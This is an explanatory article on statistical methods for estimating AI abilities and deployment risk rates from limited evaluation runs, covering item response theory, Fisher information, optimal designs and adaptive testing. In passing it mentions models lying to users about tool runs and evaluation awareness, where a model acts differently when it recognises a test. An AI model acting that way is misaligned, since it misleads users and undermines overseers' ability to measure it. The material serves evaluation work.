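# Choosing evaluation samples to estimate the hidden capability and risk parameters of AI systems

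## What an evaluation estimates, and why the choice of samples matters

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of test runs used to draw a conclusion about the system. The runs may be exam questions for a language model, programming tasks that an AI agent works on for hours, or prompts meant to get a model to do something it should refuse. The evaluator usually records each run as a pass or a fail and reports the share of passes. But people seldom want to know only how the system did on those runs. They want to know how capable it is, how long a task it can handle, or how often it will misbehave once it has users. Nobody can measure these quantities directly, so an evaluator has to infer them from the system's responses. Statisticians call them latent parameters.

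Evaluators can afford only a limited number of runs. Taking a single model through all of HELM, a large collection of tests, uses over 4,000 hours of GPU time or about $10,000 in fees, according to figures cited in *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The choice of runs matters because some constrain the parameter far more tightly than others.

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to explain the difference between scoring and measuring. The height of the mercury is a score. People trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. People often lack this kind of understanding for a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of marking). If one model gets 86% and another 84%, the gap may come from ability, the questions the benchmark's makers happened to write, or chance in the answers.

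A percentage score can be read in two ways. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy are also uncertain due to the benchmark including only a sample of those questions. Neither is by itself a measure of ability, because a weak model on easy questions and a strong model on hard ones can both score 70%.

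### Three kinds of target

AI evaluations often estimate one of three kinds of latent parameter: an ability, a point on a response curve, or the probability of a behaviour on inputs from real use.

An ability is a position on a scale that models and test items share, so a model tends to pass items below its position and fail items above it. The scale has no natural zero or unit, as *BRIDGE* (2026) points out. By convention, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models that the evaluator used to set up the scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "ability" only for performance within a stated benchmark domain and test protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

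A familiar word like "safety" may also cover several abilities, so naming it as the target of an evaluation does not specify which parameter to estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

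A point on a response curve is the difficulty at which a system's chance of success falls to some chosen level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known example, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure is appealing because it is expressed in hours, which people understand even if they have never seen an ability scale.

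The deployment rate of a behaviour is the probability that a released system shows it on an input from real use. The behaviour might be, for example, lying to the user about a tool the system claims to have run. The rate depends on both the system and its users, so it can change when users ask for different things, even if the model stays the same.

### The response curve

To get from passes and fails to an ability, an evaluator needs a rule that connects them. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, supplies one. Its most common form in AI evaluation is the two-parameter logistic curve:

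P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that the model passes the item, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and exp is the exponential function. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ, and P is one half when the two are equal. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises as θ passes b.

In this example, model A has ability θ = 1, a stronger model B has ability θ = 2, and every item has discrimination a = 1.5. For an easy item with difficulty b = −2, a(θ − b) for model A is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, so P is about 0.99. The other values are calculated the same way.

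| Item | Difficulty b | P for model A (θ = 1) | P for model B (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −4 | 0.9994 | 0.9999 |
| Easy | −2 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Matched to A | 1 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
| Between A and B | 1.5 | 0.321 | 0.679 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.047 | 0.182 |

If both models answer 1,000 of the very easy items, model A fails about one in 1,800 and model B about one in 8,100, so the chance that both get a perfect score is roughly one half. When that happens, their records are identical and no analysis of them can rank the models. On a test of only 20 items of difficulty 1.5, model B outscores model A more than 98 times in 100.

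*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows the same loss in a simulation where the items stayed fixed while the average ability of the simulated test-takers rose. When a quarter of them answered every item correctly, the number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth had fallen from 369 to about 43.

This problem is common in real benchmarks. Across 18 benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text, *MMGist* (2026) found that 49.7% of the items had an average accuracy above 90%. Very hard items do not solve the problem. All 12 models in that study failed 695 of the 23,250 items, and a manual check traced 27.8% of these failures to defects in the items, such as wrong answer keys. Sets of long tasks for agents also saturate. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, called its enlarged task suite "nearly saturated" in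 its February 2026 progress report, and by November it had added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Discrimination matters as much as difficulty. If the item between A and B had a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the two pass probabilities would be 0.44 and 0.56, and it would take many more items like it to tell the models apart. Truong and Koyejo prove that if every item has the same discrimination (the Rasch model), the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, so a percentage score loses none of it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption of equal discrimination on their eight benchmarks and rejected it on every one. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

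The effect on the ranking varies in practice. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.857 between estimated ability and raw accuracy across 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Some models therefore rank differently on the two measures, but with so few models, part of the disagreement may be noise in the ability estimates.

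The curve is an assumption and can be wrong. The two-parameter curve falls to zero at low ability, but even a model with very low ability passes a four-option multiple-choice question about a quarter of the time by guessing. A three-parameter version adds a floor to account for guessing.

### Bias, variance, standard error and prior

If an evaluator repeated an evaluation many times, with new items and new runs each time, the estimates would vary around some average.

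Bias is the gap between the average estimate over repeated evaluations and the true value. If a system misbehaves on 2% of inputs and the automatic grader misses a quarter of those cases, the estimates will average about 1.5%, whether the evaluator runs a thousand prompts or a million.

Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. If a system passes 80% of a population of items, the variance of its pass rate over 100 independently drawn items is 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which here is 0.04, or four percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it to two points takes 400 items.

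A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the parameter before seeing any responses. It affects the estimate most when there are few responses. If a model passes ten items out of ten, the two-parameter curve on its own gives no best estimate of ability, because a higher θ always fits a perfect record better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that prior and ten items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, the most probable ability after ten passes is about 1.5. Ten more passes on similar items raise it only to about 1.8. Both estimates depend a good deal on the prior, which is another sign that the items were too easy.

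More samples reduce an estimate's variance but not its bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers, and found that reliability rises with the number of items and then levels off, because a judge that favors particular models does so on every new item. On three of the four benchmarks, two judges with 30 items did better than a single judge could have done with any number of items.

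### Why the best sample depends on the target

To locate an ability, the useful items are those that the model passes about half the time. The evaluator cannot guess the result in advance, so the result carries news. Zhuang and colleagues give a toy version: a system that passes an item of difficulty 0.6 and fails one of difficulty 0.8 probably has an ability in between, and there is little point in trying it on anything much harder. (Fisher information, a measure of how far an observation should narrow an estimate, turns this intuition into a formula.)

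The best items depend on which point on the curve the evaluation is meant to estimate. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not publish a 99% horizon, the length of task that a system completes 99 times in 100, because estimating it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time with human workers.

An estimate of a deployment rate must account for how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose that one input in a thousand is an awkward request on which a system misbehaves 10% of the time, and that on all other inputs it misbehaves once in 100,000. The rate in use is then 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 11 in 100,000. An evaluator looking for failures might test equal numbers of awkward and ordinary requests. The raw failure rate on that test would be about 5%, which is about 450 times too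 high. A larger test with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

To avoid this error, the evaluator can either draw inputs at random from real use or keep the lopsided test and reweight it. Reweighting means multiplying each result by the input type's share in use divided by its share in the test. The weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 for awkward requests and 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 for ordinary ones, and the weighted average is again 11 in 100,000. Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows the shares in use, at least roughly.

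*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares the two kinds of sample on real traffic. The researchers took a uniform sample of past conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared the results with those from a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in use later changed by at least half, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance. The difficult prompts are therefore a poor guide to frequency, though they may still be the better place to look for rare and severe failures, which their designers chose them to find.

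The opposite mistake, testing ability with a random sample of everyday requests, is just as easy to make. A strong model can probably do most of what those requests ask, so the sample would work much like the thousand very easy items.

### The working sequence

Nearly all of these methods are older than language models. Zhuang and colleagues trace the testing methods to work on human examinations in the 1950s, and exams such as the GRE now choose questions to suit each candidate. The methods for dividing a budget among observations come from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which observations to collect.

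1. State the target. This means the parameter, the inputs it refers to, and the exact system. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, count the model version, its settings, its tools and its token budget as part of the description, and a change in any of them may change the answer.

2. Choose a response model. The two-parameter curve suits pass-or-fail items that vary in difficulty. For a deployment rate a simple proportion, weighted if necessary, may do.

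3. Value the candidate items. The evaluator estimates difficulty and discrimination from the responses of earlier models, a step known as calibration, and works out how much each item should add. The question-writers' own labels are a weak substitute: on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found little relation between labelled difficulty and difficulty for the 22 models it tested.

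4. Simulate the plan. The evaluator invents systems whose parameters are known, generates responses for them, and checks how close the planned analysis comes to the truth. School testing does this routinely. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, the technical report of an American testing programme, takes its figures for bias from simulation, where there is a true value to compare with.

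5. Run the evaluation, or its first batch.

6. Update the estimate. In adaptive testing the new estimate also decides which item comes next.

7. Stop by a rule that was in place before the first run, for instance when the standard error falls below a set value or the money runs out.

8. Check that the result carries over to use. The real system may have other tools, other users and longer conversations than the test had, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) may change its behaviour.

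The evaluator often has to return to earlier steps. If the simulation gives a standard error of 0.5 where the decision needs 0.2, the evaluator has to find better items, get a larger budget, or settle for a coarser question, and it is much better to learn this before the runs than after them. No simulation can settle the last step, though, because the evaluator specifies how the simulated systems behave in use. The *Conclusion* of the Stanford course book on AI measurement science treats reliability as a solved problem, in the sense that good tools for it exist, but treats validity, or whether a test measures what its makers intend, as unsolved. Establishing validity takes knowledge of the domain and evidence from outside the test.

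## Calculating how much a sample tells

A test result is useful if it is noticeably more probable at one ability level than at another. Fisher information measures this, and an evaluator can calculate it before running any tests.

### One item, one unknown

Take an item whose difficulty b and discrimination a the evaluator already knows, and write y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail. The log-probability of the result is

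y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

What matters is how steeply this changes with θ. On the two-parameter curve P rises with θ at the rate aP(1 − P), and after some cancelling the slope of the log-probability is

a(y − P)

The slope is positive after a pass, which favours a higher ability, and negative after a fail. Surprising results give steep slopes. If P = 0.95, a fail gives −0.95a and a pass only 0.05a. But surprising results are also rare, so Fisher information averages the squared slope over both outcomes:

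P × a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) × a²P² = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is one half, which is why items that a system passes half the time are valuable. Information from independent items adds up. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as the starting point for choosing test items for language models.

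Under the Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate of the ability is at least one divided by the total information. The standard error is therefore at least one divided by the square root of the total information. The figures below are for a = 1. "Distance" is the gap between the system's ability and the items' difficulty, in either direction.

| Distance | Pass rate if too easy | Information per item | Standard error from 100 items | Items needed for 0.20 |
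|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 553 |

An error of one unit in matching item difficulty to the system's capability slightly increases the number of items needed for the same precision. An error of three units requires about 5.5 times as many items, whether they are too easy or too hard.

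Information depends on the square of discrimination, so when an item's difficulty matches the system's ability, an item with a = 1.5 carries 2.25 times as much information as one with a = 1. This advantage disappears as the gap between difficulty and ability grows. At a gap of two units, the item with a = 1.5 carries 0.102 and the item with a = 1 carries 0.105. At three units, the first carries only about half as much as the second. Highly discriminating items are therefore worth choosing only if the evaluator already has a fair idea of the system's ability.

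The bound is a best case. With many items, the maximum likelihood estimate (the ability at which the observed results are most probable) comes close to it. With few items it may not, and a perfect record leaves no such estimate, though the formula does not show this. An estimate that uses a prior is biased, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Roughly speaking, the prior adds information, and a bell-shaped prior with standard deviation 1 adds one unit, the same as four matched items with a = 1.

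### Several unknowns

So far we have assumed that the slope of the success curve is known, but an evaluator who tests one system on tasks of known difficulty may have to estimate both where the curve crosses 50% (θ) and how steep it is (a).

Running every task at a single difficulty, b, cannot determine both the system's 50% point, θ, and the slope, a, because the runs estimate only the pass rate at that difficulty. If the pass rate is 55%, the evaluator learns that a(θ − b) is about 0.2. The 50% point may be 0.1 units above the tasks' difficulty with a slope of 2, or 0.4 units above it with a slope of 0.5. More runs at the same difficulty will estimate the pass rate more precisely, but they will not show which combination is correct.

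With two unknowns, Fisher information becomes a matrix. For one run at difficulty b it is

| P(1 − P) × | θ | a |
|---|---|---|
| **θ** | a² | a(θ − b) |
| **a** | a(θ − b) | (θ − b)² |

The diagonal entries measure the information about each unknown on its own. The other two measure how much the same results depend on both unknowns, so that an error in one could be mistaken for an error in the other. Matrices from separate runs add up as before, and the inverse of the total replaces "one divided by the information". At exactly 50% success, θ − b is zero, so every entry except the first is zero and the run gives information about the position but not the slope. If all runs have the same difficulty, whatever that difficulty is, the total has determinant zero and no inverse.

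### Choosing what to minimise

A matrix of variances is harder to minimise than a single variance, because one design may be better for the position and another for the slope. In *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), Kiefer and Wolfowitz posed the general problem as choosing the values at which to observe and the proportion of observations to make at each, a form that people still use. For a single coefficient, the best design can differ greatly from common practice. To estimate the cubic term of a cubic curve between −1 and 1, they put a sixth of the observations at each end and a third at each of −½ and ½. Equally spaced observations need over 38% more runs for the same variance. For several coefficients, they note that the experimenter has a choice of criteria, most of which are now named by letters.

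- D-optimality minimises the area (with more unknowns, the volume) of the joint region of uncertainty. This amounts to maximising the determinant of the information matrix.
- A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances, or a weighted sum.
- c-optimality minimises the variance of one chosen quantity, such as the ability alone.
- V-optimality, also called I-optimality, minimises the average variance of predictions over a chosen set of cases.

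The D-optimal design for the logistic curve is short enough to derive. Put half the runs at a difficulty where a(θ − b) = c and half where it is −c. The off-diagonal entries cancel, and the determinant is proportional to the square of

c × P(1 − P)

where P is the pass rate at the easier difficulty. A small c leaves the two difficulties too close together to show the slope. A large c makes almost every result predictable. The product is greatest at c = 1.5434, the value that *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) also gives. The corresponding pass rates, as *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) reports them, are 0.824 and 0.176. So the evaluator should spend half the runs on tasks that the system passes about 82% of the time and half on tasks that it passes about 18% of the time.

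The other criteria split the runs differently, as the table below shows for 100 runs and a true slope of 1. For V-optimality, the predictions are the log-odds of success on tasks with difficulties spread evenly from three units below the system's ability to three units above it.

| Criterion | Best pass rates | Standard error of θ | Standard error of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, for θ alone | 50% | 0.20 | none possible |
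| A | 79% and 21% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| D | 82% and 18% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| V | 83% and 17% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| c, for a alone | 92% and 8% | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Three of the designs are nearly the same, so the choice among their criteria makes little difference. The two designs that target a single parameter are far apart, and each gives a poor estimate of the other's parameter. The A-optimal row is somewhat suspect because its criterion adds a variance in units of difficulty to a variance in units of slope. Rescaling difficulty therefore changes the A-optimal pass rates but not the D-optimal ones.

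*Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995), a review of the field, describes an equivalence theorem that gives a simple check on whether a proposed design is D-optimal. It is enough to consider the effect of adding a little of each possible observation in turn. In the two-unknown case, each candidate run gets a number, and the design is optimal if none exceeds 2. Runs at 82% and 18% success get exactly 2 and a run at 50% gets 1.72, so moving some of the budget to runs at 50% would make the design worse.

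All this assumes that tasks of the right difficulty exist. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) shows that when the available difficulties all lie on one side of the 50% point, one of the two best difficulties is the available one closest to that point. Suppose the system passes even the hardest available tasks 60% of the time. The D-optimal plan puts half the runs on those tasks and half on tasks with a pass rate of about 94%. By the determinant criterion, this plan needs about 1.6 times as many runs as the unrestricted design. That is a fairly modest increase for a task suite that has begun to saturate, but the result depends heavily on the curve having the assumed shape in the region where there are no tasks.

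V-optimality suits an evaluator who cares about performance on tasks that the test leaves out, as Krumdick and colleagues do. They gave 65 language models the same 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and described each model by several abilities instead of one. With several abilities, picking the items with the largest total information, meaning the sum of the diagonal entries, can go badly wrong. In the two-unknown example above, the largest sum comes from putting every run at the single difficulty where the success rate is 89%, which again makes it impossible to separate position from slope. Krumdick and colleagues instead chose each item by how much it was expected to reduce the variance of predictions on the target items. After 16 items, their predictions of a new model's scores on 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Dividing each item's value by the number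 of tokens it was expected to use reduced the tokens needed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. The main analysis left out reasoning models, whose token use varies more, so the reduction may be different for them.

An older example shows how much the quantity being estimated matters, even when the model and the data stay the same. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe an experiment in which researchers took 18 blood samples from horses over two days to track a drug's concentration. The sampling times were fairly good for estimating when the concentration peaked and how high, with expected variances 1.3 and 1.4 times the lowest achievable, but for total exposure to the drug the variance was 3.2 times the lowest achievable. The best design for estimating the time of the peak takes 58% of its samples in the first hour, while the best design for total exposure takes 96% of them at about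 13 and 40 hours.

### The best design depends on the answer

The D-optimal rule gives target pass rates, but the evaluator has to choose tasks. Finding tasks that a system passes 82% of the time requires knowing the system's ability and slope, which the evaluation is meant to estimate.

*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* shows how much the best task difficulties depend on the slope of the curve. For a curve centred at zero, they are ±3.09 if the slope is 0.5, ±1.54 if it is 1 and ±0.77 if it is 2. Each slope therefore requires entirely different tasks, even though the pass rates are the same in all three cases.

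This does not happen in ordinary linear regression, where the variance of the estimates depends on where the observations are taken and not on the true line. The D-optimal design for that case puts half the observations at each end of the range. Chaloner and Verdinelli point out that with pass-or-fail results, this design could quite possibly lead to every run passing at one end and every run failing at the other, which would yield no useful estimate.

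The simplest approach is to guess the parameters and use the best design for that guess, which statisticians call a locally optimal design. This can be reasonable when the guess is good, but pass-or-fail testing is among the cases more sensitive to a bad guess. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) compared the best two-point designs for a single guess with those for a prior around it. For the gamma model of positive quantities and the Poisson model of counts, the best points stayed the same when the prior's mean equaled the guess. For the logistic model, which describes pass-or-fail results, one of the two points moved under all six priors.

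**Averaging over a prior.** An evaluator who can assign a prior probability to each plausible ability can choose the design that performs best on average under that prior. Chaloner and Verdinelli work through a case that closely resembles an AI evaluation, with mice in place of runs and doses in place of difficulties. A University of Minnesota laboratory wanted to find the dose of a drug that kills half the animals. It had already run 54 similar experiments, each testing ten mice at each of six equally spaced doses, and those results supply a prior for the next experiment.

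With a prior concentrated around the middle of the past results, the best design used four doses, closer together than the laboratory's six. The laboratory's design had an expected variance 1.52 times as large. Dropping its highest and lowest doses and sharing the mice among the other four reduced this ratio to 1.13. With a flat prior over the same range, the best design used five doses, spread more widely, and the ratio for the laboratory's original design was already 1.13. Spacing doses evenly was therefore sensible only for people who did not know roughly what to expect.

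In general, a narrow prior gives almost the locally optimal design, with as many distinct difficulties as there are unknowns, and a wider prior usually calls for more difficulties. Chaloner and Verdinelli count the extra difficulties as an advantage. A two-parameter curve can pass exactly through any two different pass rates between 0 and 1, so a third difficulty is needed to detect that the curve is the wrong shape.

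**Guarding against the worst case.** An evaluator who distrusts the prior can look for the design that minimises the largest standard error over a plausible range of abilities. Suppose ability lies between −2 and 2, with a = 1 and a budget of 100 items. If every item has difficulty 0, the standard error is 0.20 for a system in the middle of the range and 0.31 for one at either end. If half the items have difficulty −1.5 and half 1.5, the standard error falls to 0.28 at the ends but rises to 0.26 in the middle. The worst-case rule favours the second plan because its largest standard error is smaller. Averaging the variance evenly over the range would instead favour the first, with a typical standard error of 0.24 against 0.26. The right choice depends on how bad it would be to measure an unusually strong or weak system poorly, which is not a statistical question.

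**Proceeding in stages.** The evaluator can also spend part of the budget on a broad first batch, estimate the parameters, and use the estimate to choose the next batch. (Adaptive testing does this with batches of one item.) Stages can help when results are pass-or-fail, because earlier results then affect which observations are best, but they gain nothing in a linear model with a known error variance. Chaloner and Verdinelli are still cautious about working in stages. In the mouse experiment, each result took a week, so choosing 60 doses one at a time would have stretched seven days into many months, and conditions might have changed in that time. They think batches are more practical but worry that conditions may differ between them. A similar problem arises with a hosted model if its developer can update it between batches.

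### Expected information gain

Fisher information describes the curve around one value of the parameter. When there are few results, or when the plausible values are far apart, it is more natural to measure how much a result should change the evaluator's beliefs as a whole. Lindley (1956) based such a measure on Claude Shannon's theory of communication in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*.

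Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. The expected information gain of an item is the entropy of the prior over θ minus the average entropy that will remain after the result. By Bayes' rule it is also

entropy of the result − average entropy of the result if θ were known

which is usually the easier form to calculate.

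Suppose an evaluator has an unlabelled system that is equally likely to be model A or model B from the first section, which have abilities 1 and 2. On an item of difficulty 1.5, A has a pass rate of 0.321 and B has a pass rate of 0.679. Before the run, a pass is as likely as a fail, so the entropy of the result is 1 bit. If the evaluator knew which model it was, the entropy would still be 0.905 bits, so the gain is 0.095 bits. For the very easy item of difficulty −4, the gain is about 0.0001 bits, roughly 900 times less.

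The subtraction matters because a result can be uncertain without being informative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a language model asks questions to identify a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is very uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but it would be nearly as uncertain (0.88 bits) if the model knew who the person was, so the question is expected to provide only 0.01 bits of information. Asking whether the person is European is expected to provide 0.80 bits. In an evaluation, a task with a broken checker that passes work at random has the same problem as the thrash metal question. Its discrimination is zero, even though its 50% pass rate looks ideal. An evaluator who picks items only because their pass rates are near 50% will collect such tasks.

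The two approaches to information are closely related. Chaloner and Verdinelli show that in a linear model with normal errors, maximising the expected information gain is the same as D-optimality with a prior. For logistic curves and large samples, it is approximately the same as maximising the logarithm of the information matrix's determinant, averaged over the prior. Expected information gain is also manageable to calculate for pass-or-fail items, because they have finitely many possible results. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) list all the possible results, draw a set of plausible values of θ, and average over those values.

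Lindley intended the measure for experiments that seek knowledge rather than inform a decision. Many AI evaluations do inform a decision, such as whether a system's ability is above a threshold that triggers extra safeguards. If the system is already clearly above the threshold, a more precise estimate doesn't help that decision. The evaluator can treat whether the ability is above the threshold as the unknown in the formula, or use Chaloner and Verdinelli's more general scheme, which assigns a value to each possible decision and chooses the design with the highest expected value.

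An evaluator who works in stages will usually pick the item with the largest immediate expected gain. This is short-sighted when the most useful step is one that makes later steps informative. Suppose a system is either strong or weak, and works properly with only one of two tool set-ups, each equally likely to be the right one. A test with the right set-up shows for certain whether the system is strong, while the result with the wrong one is a coin toss. The evaluator has two steps and can use one of them to check which set-up works.

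Checking the set-up reveals nothing about ability, so its immediate gain is zero. A test with either set-up gains 0.19 bits, so the short-sighted evaluator runs a test first. Whatever that evaluator does next, the expected total is at most 0.5 bits. An evaluator who plans both steps checks the set-up first, then runs the right test and gains the full bit.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, found the same pattern in trained models. They rewarded language models for the information they would gain over one step or over several. In a diagnosis task where the model first had to obtain context that was uninformative by itself, the two-step version was much better at identifying the disease. Planning further ahead brought smaller benefits in the open-ended guessing game Twenty Questions. It also takes more computation, because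 the number of possible sequences of items and results grows quickly with each step. Choosing one step ahead probably loses little when the items come from a ready-made pool on a single ability scale and no item unlocks another. The case for planning is stronger when some early runs are used to find out how the system should be tested.

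## Choosing the next item from the results so far

Adaptive testing suits a ready-made pool of items that measure a single ability. Once the evaluator has calibrated the pool, a program runs this loop for each new model:

1. Start from an estimate of the model's ability, usually the average of the earlier models.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate, and choose the item with the most.
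3. Run that item and record the response.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the responses so far.
5. Stop if the stopping rule allows it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

### One model, four questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Ninety-five are easy, with difficulty −1, and four harder ones have difficulties 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. These 99 all have discrimination 1.5. The last has difficulty 0.5 and a discrimination of only 0.8. The evaluator's prior for the new model is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the loop starts from an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 1.

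| Question | Difficulty | Chance of a pass beforehand | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| First | 0 | 50% | pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Second | 1 | 32% | pass | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Third | 1.5 | 32% | fail | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Fourth | 2 | 14% | fail | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The program begins with the question of difficulty 0, which has the most information at the starting estimate, and the model passes it. The new estimate is the most probable ability given the prior and the response. With this prior, it is the value of θ for which

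θ = Σ a(y − P)

The sum runs over the questions answered so far, with y and P as before. After one pass the solution is 0.49, because P at that value is 0.675 and 1.5 × (1 − 0.675) = 0.49. The standard error is 1/√(1 + Σ a²P(1 − P)), where the 1 under the square root is the information in the prior.

The program's second choice is the question of difficulty 1, because it discriminates better than the question of difficulty 0.5. The easier question now matches the estimate almost exactly, but its information is only 0.16, compared with 0.49 for the harder one. The model passes again, then fails the next two questions. The last failure moves the estimate by less than 0.1, because the model had only a 14% chance of passing that question.

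A standard error of 0.62 is still large, and the benchmark has almost no suitable questions left. If the estimate stayed near 0.73, reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take nearly 60 easy questions. With an unlimited supply of perfectly matched questions of discrimination 1.5, the whole test would need only 18. An adaptive test can choose only from the questions that exist, so it cannot make up for a benchmark that is much too easy.

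### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of items. This makes the amount of testing predictable but leaves some models with much less precise estimates than others. The main alternative is to stop when the standard error falls below a set value. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of rule in simulation, then tested 38 models on questions from a Chinese medical examination, stopping at a standard error of 0.3. The tests used an average of about 37 of the 2,815 questions (1.3%), and their estimates correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the full set.

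A rule that stops testing at a target precision usually also needs a minimum and maximum number of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum of 30 items to keep the estimates stable for very weak and very strong models, and a maximum of 500 to limit the cost.

The required precision depends on how the evaluator will use the estimate. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) stopped asking questions once the estimate's standard error was smaller than the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, one model needed about 20 questions to reach this precision early in its training and over 80 midway through.

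If only the ranking matters, the evaluator can stop as soon as it is settled. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, calculate the probability that model i is better than model j as

Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SE is a model's standard error. They stop when this probability is above 97.5% or below 2.5% for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, or when the budget runs out, in which case they can report a tie. Two models half a unit apart need standard errors of about 0.18 each to meet this rule. For two models that are two units apart, 0.72 is enough, which takes only a sixteenth of the information. A precision rule would spend as much on the second pair as on the first.

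When the ordering of two models is unsettled, testing either one helps to settle it, so the choice can depend on cost. Balkır and colleagues pick the model with the largest SE²/((n + 1)c), where n is the number of items it has already had and c is its price per item. Their procedure used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less than adaptive tests of fixed length. They tested it on tasks such as summarization and translation, where outputs get graded scores instead of a pass or a fail. The orderings it marked as settled were right 99% of the time. The lead authors work at the evaluation vendor Trismik. They estimate that calibrating a dataset recovers its cost only after about 70 model evaluations, so the method suits a team that keeps testing new models on the same items.

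### Getting back to a benchmark score

The model in the example passed two of its four questions, but 50% is a very poor estimate of its score on the whole benchmark because the program had picked questions that were hard for this model. If the pool has enough questions at every level of difficulty, a weak model and a strong one will both pass roughly half of an adaptive test, since the strong one gets harder questions.

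The fitted curves can supply the missing results. The evaluator keeps the observed responses and uses the predicted pass probability for every question that the model did not answer:

score = (observed passes + Σ P over the unused questions) / number of questions

At θ = 0.73, the model has a 93% chance of answering each of the 95 easy questions correctly and a 55% chance on the one with low discrimination. The expected total is 2 + 88.4 + 0.5, so the reconstructed score is 91%. The score would be 82% at one standard error below the estimate and 95% at one above. The range is lopsided because the curve flattens near the top.

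The reconstruction is only as accurate as the curves it uses. As a safeguard, She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, also tried combining it with a plain weighted pass rate for fixed sets of questions, giving the pass rate more weight if the reconstruction had large errors on past runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead used earlier models to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the short test's score and the estimated ability.

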